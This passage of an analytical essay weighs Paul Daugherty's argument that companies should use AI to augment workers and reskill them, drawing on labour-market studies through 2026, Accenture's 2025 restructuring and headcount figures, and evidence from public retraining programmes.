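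Sebastian Raisch and Sebastian Krakowski question whether a company can choose augmentation and stick to it. Their article *Artificial Intelligence and Management* (2021) describes *Human + Machine* as one of three business books that advise companies to put augmentation first. They argue that augmentation and automation can't be kept apart over time. For example, when a recruiter corrects an AI system's assessments, the corrections help the system improve. Once it is reliable enough, the company can let it assess candidates alone. If conditions change, people may have to get involved again.

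This complicates Daugherty and Wilson's advice that workers teach AI systems as part of their ordinary jobs. Acemoglu and colleagues write, "Few employees would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them". *Only Humans Need Apply* (2016), by Thomas Davenport and Julia Kirby, was another of the three books. Davenport, long an advocate of augmentation, has since become more worried about what AI will do to jobs.

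### Should governments steer AI?

Daugherty mainly advises managers. Acemoglu and colleagues don't think good advice will be enough, and they propose nine kinds of public policy. One would equalise the taxes on hiring and training workers and on buying equipment or software, so that companies no longer save tax by automating. In health care, where US government insurance pays 43% of a $4.9 trillion bill, officials could set payment rates that favour care by nurse practitioners with AI tools. New intellectual property rules could give workers some control over AI systems trained on their work, and looser licensing would let people with better tools take on tasks now reserved for other professions. The remaining proposals are research grants, competitions for public funding, stronger antitrust enforcement, a formal say for workers and more AI expertise inside government.

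The economist Joshua Gans doubts that anyone knows what the goal of pro-worker AI is. In *WTF is pro-worker AI*, he complains that the definition in the essay he criticizes left him unsure what would count. AEI's *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) adds that technology's effects on jobs depend on millions of business decisions that no Washington plan can anticipate.

The essay itself gives these critics some support. It praises Empowerment Companion, an AI assistant that guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results, and criticises Amazon Flex, an app that Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that the two differ mainly in what their owners want from them rather than in their technology. An official deciding whether to approve or subsidise such a tool couldn't tell from its design how employers would use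 it. This is a serious problem for targeted subsidies, but much less of one for the tax proposal, which doesn't require anyone to decide which tools are good for workers.

### What Daugherty could reply

Daugherty's best reply to the argument about incentives is competition. In the example of the $100 million product, a new company could hire the same workers for a little over $45 million and make almost $55 million, more than the automated firm's $47 million. Where such competitors can enter the market, firms that automate badly should lose business to firms that use people well. But competition pushes companies to be efficient, and a rival that redesigns its work can also win with fewer employees, as the support centre shows.

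Daugherty could reply more strongly with historical evidence, which supports his argument about new jobs much better than his own list of trainers, explainers and sustainers does. Acemoglu and colleagues cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had occupational specialties that didn't exist in 1940. "Data scientist" became a job title in 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 of them, with median earnings of $113,000. Labour's share of income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century despite a great deal of automation, which Acemoglu and colleagues attribute above all to new tasks.

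The same history includes long periods that went badly for workers. British weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century, and wages recovered only later. In the United States, new work between 1940 and 1980 appeared largely where people already worked, including factories and offices. After 1980, automation mostly displaced production and clerical workers, while much of the new work was in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often require more education. Labour's share of value added in American manufacturing fell from 74% in 1981 to 46% in 2016. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the slower growth of employment in recent decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. New tasks may well appear again, but they may not come quickly or go to the people who need them.

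### What happened to jobs by late 2026

The most detailed employment data come from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*. They used records from ADP, an American payroll company, to follow 3.5 to 5 million employees a month at the same set of firms until June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by exposure to AI. They found no widespread job loss. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% after ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%.

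Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. For every 100 who worked in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, there were 89 by June 2026. In the other three fifths, there were 110 for every 100. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs (89 ÷ 110 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came from reduced hiring, not more departures. The support centre would shrink in the same way if it stopped replacing some of the people who left.

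One result supports Daugherty's distinction between using AI to complement workers and using it to replace them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used data from Anthropic on whether people in each occupation used its model Claude mainly to hand over tasks or to get help with them. Young people's employment fell in occupations where automation was common, while overall employment was flat or rose where AI mostly complemented workers, especially among experienced workers. The pattern for complementary use is less clear in more recent usage data. Conversations with Claude are also an imperfect guide to how employers use AI.

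The study doesn't establish that AI caused the gap, and its authors say so. When they compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18 percentage points to nine. Either AI is replacing knowledge that people learn at college, or something else has hurt graduates' job prospects. Exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic and were already losing that advantage before ChatGPT's release. National survey data for 2022 to 2024 show a gap of about two points, small enough to be due to chance, compared with 13 points in the payroll data.

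Iscenko and Millet (2026) call the diagnosis in an earlier version of the study flawed and raise the possibility that higher interest rates explain the decline. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this by adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, and the estimate barely changed. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from before 2020 and mainly captures effects on industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work. The decline continued after rates peaked, which is better evidence against the interest-rate explanation.

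SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, shows from the same payroll data that young workers lost ground in exposed occupations such as customer service, while employment of older workers stayed fairly stable or grew. This is puzzling if augmentation protects jobs, because the least experienced agents in the customer support study gained most from AI, and companies might have been expected to hire more beginners as a result. One possible explanation is that a company with more productive staff finds it easier to hire fewer newcomers than to dismiss people it has already trained.

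*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found a similar fall in hiring in France. Since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year. But fewer contracts ended too, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This comparison can't rule out an effect, because growing companies may be the quickest to adopt AI, which would hide any jobs it removed. Remote work also complicates the French results, because jobs people can do from home tend to be easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out.

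Call centres should show AI's effect on jobs early, since chatbots can do some of their work without a human. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* reports that worldwide headcount is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount fell from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, the first such declines in quarterly figures going back to 2009. The timing fits the spread of AI chatbots, but headcount figures don't show why companies cut jobs. Rogelberg's *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* reports that overseas call centre employment is still rising fast. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) describes continued growth in Philippine outsourcing, which employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, though that figure includes much besides call centres. Global employment could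 fall while the Philippines gains jobs if companies are moving work out of richer countries faster than they are cutting it overall.

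## Can company reskilling move workers into the new jobs?

New jobs help the workers AI displaces only if those workers can get them. Daugherty's answer is reskilling, which means training workers for different tasks or jobs, and he wants employers to do much of it. He has warned since 2018 that employers do too little.

### What Daugherty asks of employers

When *Human + Machine* came out, Murray (2018) reported in *Time* that Daugherty and Wilson expected retraining to be a significant challenge. In their view, government wasn't focused on it, business wasn't doing enough, and an education system built around four-year degrees might not suit people who had to keep learning new skills. They were more hopeful about the jobs, since most would require a basic understanding of AI, judgement and empathy, and a claims clerk wouldn't have to become a programmer.

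*How artificial intelligence is reimagining work*, Eastwood's account of a talk Daugherty and his co-author gave at MIT in May 2018, names Skillful as one of the organisations that would receive royalties from their book. Skillful helped train workers for jobs in the digital economy. Daugherty and his co-author were particularly interested in teaching mid-career workers to solve problems and analyse information, so that they could do more than basic data entry.

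By December 2023 Daugherty was making a more practical case for reskilling. "There is no AI-ready workforce you can hire a year from now", he said at the Fortune conference, according to Robison, and he thought the same would be true in two or three years. Companies would therefore have to develop the staff they had. This argument can persuade even employers who care little about their workers. But it weakens once enough people have learned to work with AI elsewhere, because a company can then hire them and let its own staff go.

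In 2025 Daugherty told CXOTalk that one thing holding AI projects back was underinvestment in people, both the specialists who build the systems and the rest of the workforce. He praised Merck and Walmart for educating all their employees about AI and involving them from the bottom up.

Teaching a whole workforce to use AI is much easier than moving someone whose job is disappearing into another one. An accountant who stays in accounting may need only a short course, but to become a data analyst she may need months of training and a vacancy to fill. Many workers apparently get no training. *If Your Company Isn't Reskilling Employees Yet* (Tank, 2026) cites a survey by the business services company Genpact in which 80% of workers were willing to learn new skills to use AI in their current job, but only 35% had reskilling available at their company and 21% had taken part.

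### What happened at Accenture

Daugherty helped lead Accenture for years, so its record is a natural test of his advice. He gave an early example in the MIT talk. Accenture automated the verification of loan and mortgage claims, then moved the staff who had done that work into analysing the claims. His theory predicts this kind of move, but Eastwood's account doesn't include how many people had verified claims, how many of them became analysts or what happened to their pay. The change was also fairly small, since the staff already knew the claims.

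A much larger test came in September 2025, when Accenture's chief executive, Julie Sweet, told investors that the company's main strategy was to train its existing staff. She added that it was "exiting" people "on a compressed timeline" where reskilling was "not a viable path for the skills we need" (Accenture, *Fourth Quarter Fiscal 2025 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript*, 2025). Daugherty had retired the year before, so these decisions were not his, although he still advised the company.

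More than 550,000 of Accenture's roughly 779,000 employees, about 70%, had learned the fundamentals of generative AI. The number of AI and data professionals had risen from 40,000 to 77,000 in two years, though Sweet did not say how much of the increase came from retraining and how much from hiring. Accenture spent $1 billion on learning and development that year and provided about 47 million hours of training. That is around 60 hours and $1,300 per employee, which is generous for keeping people up to date but wouldn't prepare many of them for a new profession.

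Accenture also set aside about $865 million for a six-month programme that combined severance pay with the disposal of two businesses it had bought. It expected to save more than $1 billion. Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Accenture's $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people* that the company planned to reinvest the savings in its business and its people.

When a company says reskilling is "not a viable path" for a worker, it is judging the time and money required, and the worker may still be able to learn the job. Suppose an employee earns $60,000 a year and would need nine months of full-time training that costs $10,000. Retraining her would cost $55,000, including her salary during the training. If severance pay and the search for someone who already has the skills cost $35,000, the company saves $20,000 by replacing her. It also avoids the risk that she finishes the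 training and leaves for a better offer.

Sweet said the departures would let Accenture "get more of the skills in we need", presumably by hiring. That is in some tension with Daugherty's warning less than two years earlier. There may have been no complete AI-ready workforce to hire, but Accenture evidently thought it could find some of the people it wanted outside the company.

### The figure of 11,000

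Many accounts of the episode, including Tank's, claim that Accenture got rid of 11,000 people it couldn't retrain. The number comes from the company's total headcount, which fell by 11,419, or 1.4%, from 790,692 at the end of May 2025 to 779,273 at the end of August, according to Deccan Herald's *Accenture cuts over 11k jobs in 3 months amid AI push*.

The fall in headcount is a net change. If 30,000 people had left during those months and 18,581 had joined, headcount would have fallen by the same amount. Some of those who left will have resigned or retired, and new hires will have offset some of the departures. The Irish Times' *Accenture to ‘exit’ staff who cannot be retrained for age of AI* (2025) reports that the company did not disclose how many jobs it had cut directly because of the restructuring, and that the layoffs would continue until the end of November. The number of people for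 whom Accenture saw no viable path could therefore be well below or well above 11,000.

Accenture also announced 19,000 job cuts in March 2023, while Daugherty was there. Fortune (2023) linked them to economic uncertainty across consulting, technology and finance. More than half were in corporate functions such as human resources, finance and legal work. The cuts are poor evidence about AI, but they show that the company was willing to cut staff on this scale before AI became the explanation.

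Sweet predicted in September 2025 that headcount would grow again, and it did:

| Date | Accenture employees |
|---|---|
| End of May 2025 | 790,692 |
| End of August 2025 | 779,273 |
| June 2026 | More than 798,000 |
| End of August 2026 | About 814,000 |

The June figure comes from Accenture's *Third Quarter Fiscal 2026 Financial Results Conference Call Transcript* (2026), and the last from an Accenture fact sheet. The workforce grew by about 4.5% in the year after the cuts began to show, and by the end of that year it was about 23,000 larger than before the cuts. Part of the growth probably came from acquisitions, on which the company expected to spend about $9 billion that year. Even so, Accenture did not use AI to shrink. The recovery is also weak evidence about reskilling, because someone who lost her job in October 2025 gains nothing when Accenture hires another person the following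 spring.

Accenture's revenue grew by about 6%, faster than its workforce. Fairfield (2026), in *Accenture CEO*, reports that Sweet credited AI with raising revenue per employee and helping the company do more with fewer new hires. Accenture plans to add workers in all its markets in 2027, including at entry level, but more slowly. This slower hiring while the business is still growing is a mild version of the "consolidation" Daugherty spoke of in 2023.

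### How well retraining works elsewhere

Researchers have tested retraining more rigorously in public and charitable programmes than inside companies. Some of the best results come from programmes that train people for a particular industry, such as health care or information technology, and then help them find work in it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviewed trials that randomly assigned eligible applicants to such a programme or to a comparison group. The programmes raised earnings by between a little over 10% and more than 30%. Much of the gain came from getting people into better-paid jobs, not just from getting more of them into work.

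These programmes screened applicants before admitting them, so the results don't show what training would do for the people they turned away. They also served mainly low-wage workers. Even after a good course, an insurance clerk with twenty years' experience may earn too much to gain from an entry-level job in another industry.

Broader US programmes have done less well. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (Fortson, Rotz and colleagues, 2017) tested federal employment services for low-income adults and displaced workers in 28 local areas. Some people were randomly assigned one-to-one help from staff, and others the same help plus access to money for training. The help from staff raised earnings, but access to training money brought no clear further gain over 30 months. Some people without access to the money found training anyway, which would make a real benefit harder to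 detect. People who took a course also spent part of the 30 months in training, which left little time for higher earnings to show.

In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US programme that offers retraining and extended income support to people who lose their jobs because of foreign trade. Some officials approved applications more readily than others, so whether a group of workers got help was partly luck. Hyman used this to compare similar workers who did and didn't get help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but their yearly advantage faded and was gone by the end of the decade. Because the programme combined training with income support, the result can't be put down to training alone.

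*How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, a 2025 study by Hyman and three colleagues, comes closest to Daugherty's question. It covers more than 1.6 million spells of participation in US job training programmes between 2012 and 2023. Hyman and colleagues compared people who trained with similar people who received only job-search help. Training raised the earnings of workers from occupations highly exposed to AI, but the gain was about 25% smaller than for workers from less exposed occupations.

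Exposed workers who trained for occupations that use AI heavily gained 29% less than exposed workers who chose more general training. This weakens the case for moving displaced workers into the new AI jobs, since many of them seem to do better by learning something else. Hyman and colleagues still estimate that workers in 25% to 40% of occupations could raise their pay by moving into more AI-intensive work. Workers weren't assigned to training at random, though, and those who choose to train may be more determined than those who don't. Nearly all the data also predate the AI agents of 2026, which can do some of the work these people trained for.

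Daugherty is therefore right that retraining can help workers, but the gains are uneven and depend heavily on whether a good job follows. Employers are well placed to retrain people because they know which jobs they will need to fill and can promise a worker one before she starts training. But they may be reluctant to teach the skills most useful to her, since other companies would often pay for those skills too and could hire her away. Daugherty's advice works best for people whose present employer has a suitable vacancy. It offers little to those whose employer is shrinking, or to young people whom nobody has hired yet, the group that fared worst in the American payroll data.

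### Does Accenture's interest discredit the argument?

Accenture sells the redesign and training that Daugherty recommends, and its own researchers produced most of his figures. According to Accenture, Sweet told investors in September 2025 that a range of client work, including teaching clients' employees new skills, was "driving our growth". In the company's results announcement that day, she described rebuilding clients' systems and processes while training their people as "what Accenture does best". By June 2026, according to Accenture, she was listing its training business, LearnVantage, among the areas of strong demand. Accenture also sponsored the 2023 conference where Daugherty spoke.

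In *The Big Con* (2023), Mariana Mazzucato and Rosie Collington argue that businesses and governments that rely heavily on consultants lose the ability to do things for themselves, and that consultancies profit from creating an impression of value that their work may not justify. They are criticizing consulting as a whole rather than Daugherty's theory of augmentation, but their first argument also applies to his advice. If a company will need to redesign jobs around AI for years, it should be wary of leaving that skill to consultants. Daugherty might answer that he tells managers to redesign processes with the people who do the work, which ought to keep some of the knowledge inside the company.

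Accenture's commercial interest is a better reason to distrust its own success stories and company surveys than to reject Daugherty's argument. The customer support study, which Accenture did not run, found gains from augmentation, and the trials of industry training show that reskilling can work.

Daugherty has also said unwelcome things about his own industry. He called generative AI "both a threat and an opportunity" for consulting and said the existing ways of doing the work were already out of date. A consultant who used to arrive with a better presentation would now need to bring a model trained on the client's data and use it to rework the business in the first meeting. This was franker than a sales pitch, but he went on to tell CXOTalk that service companies have a big role because the work is hard and clients need help with it.

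In the same interview, he described Accenture as "very good" at "transitioning and retooling talent". Accenture could support this claim by publishing how many of the people whose work it automated moved to another job in the company, how many left, and what both groups earned a year later. Training hours and course completions can't establish it.
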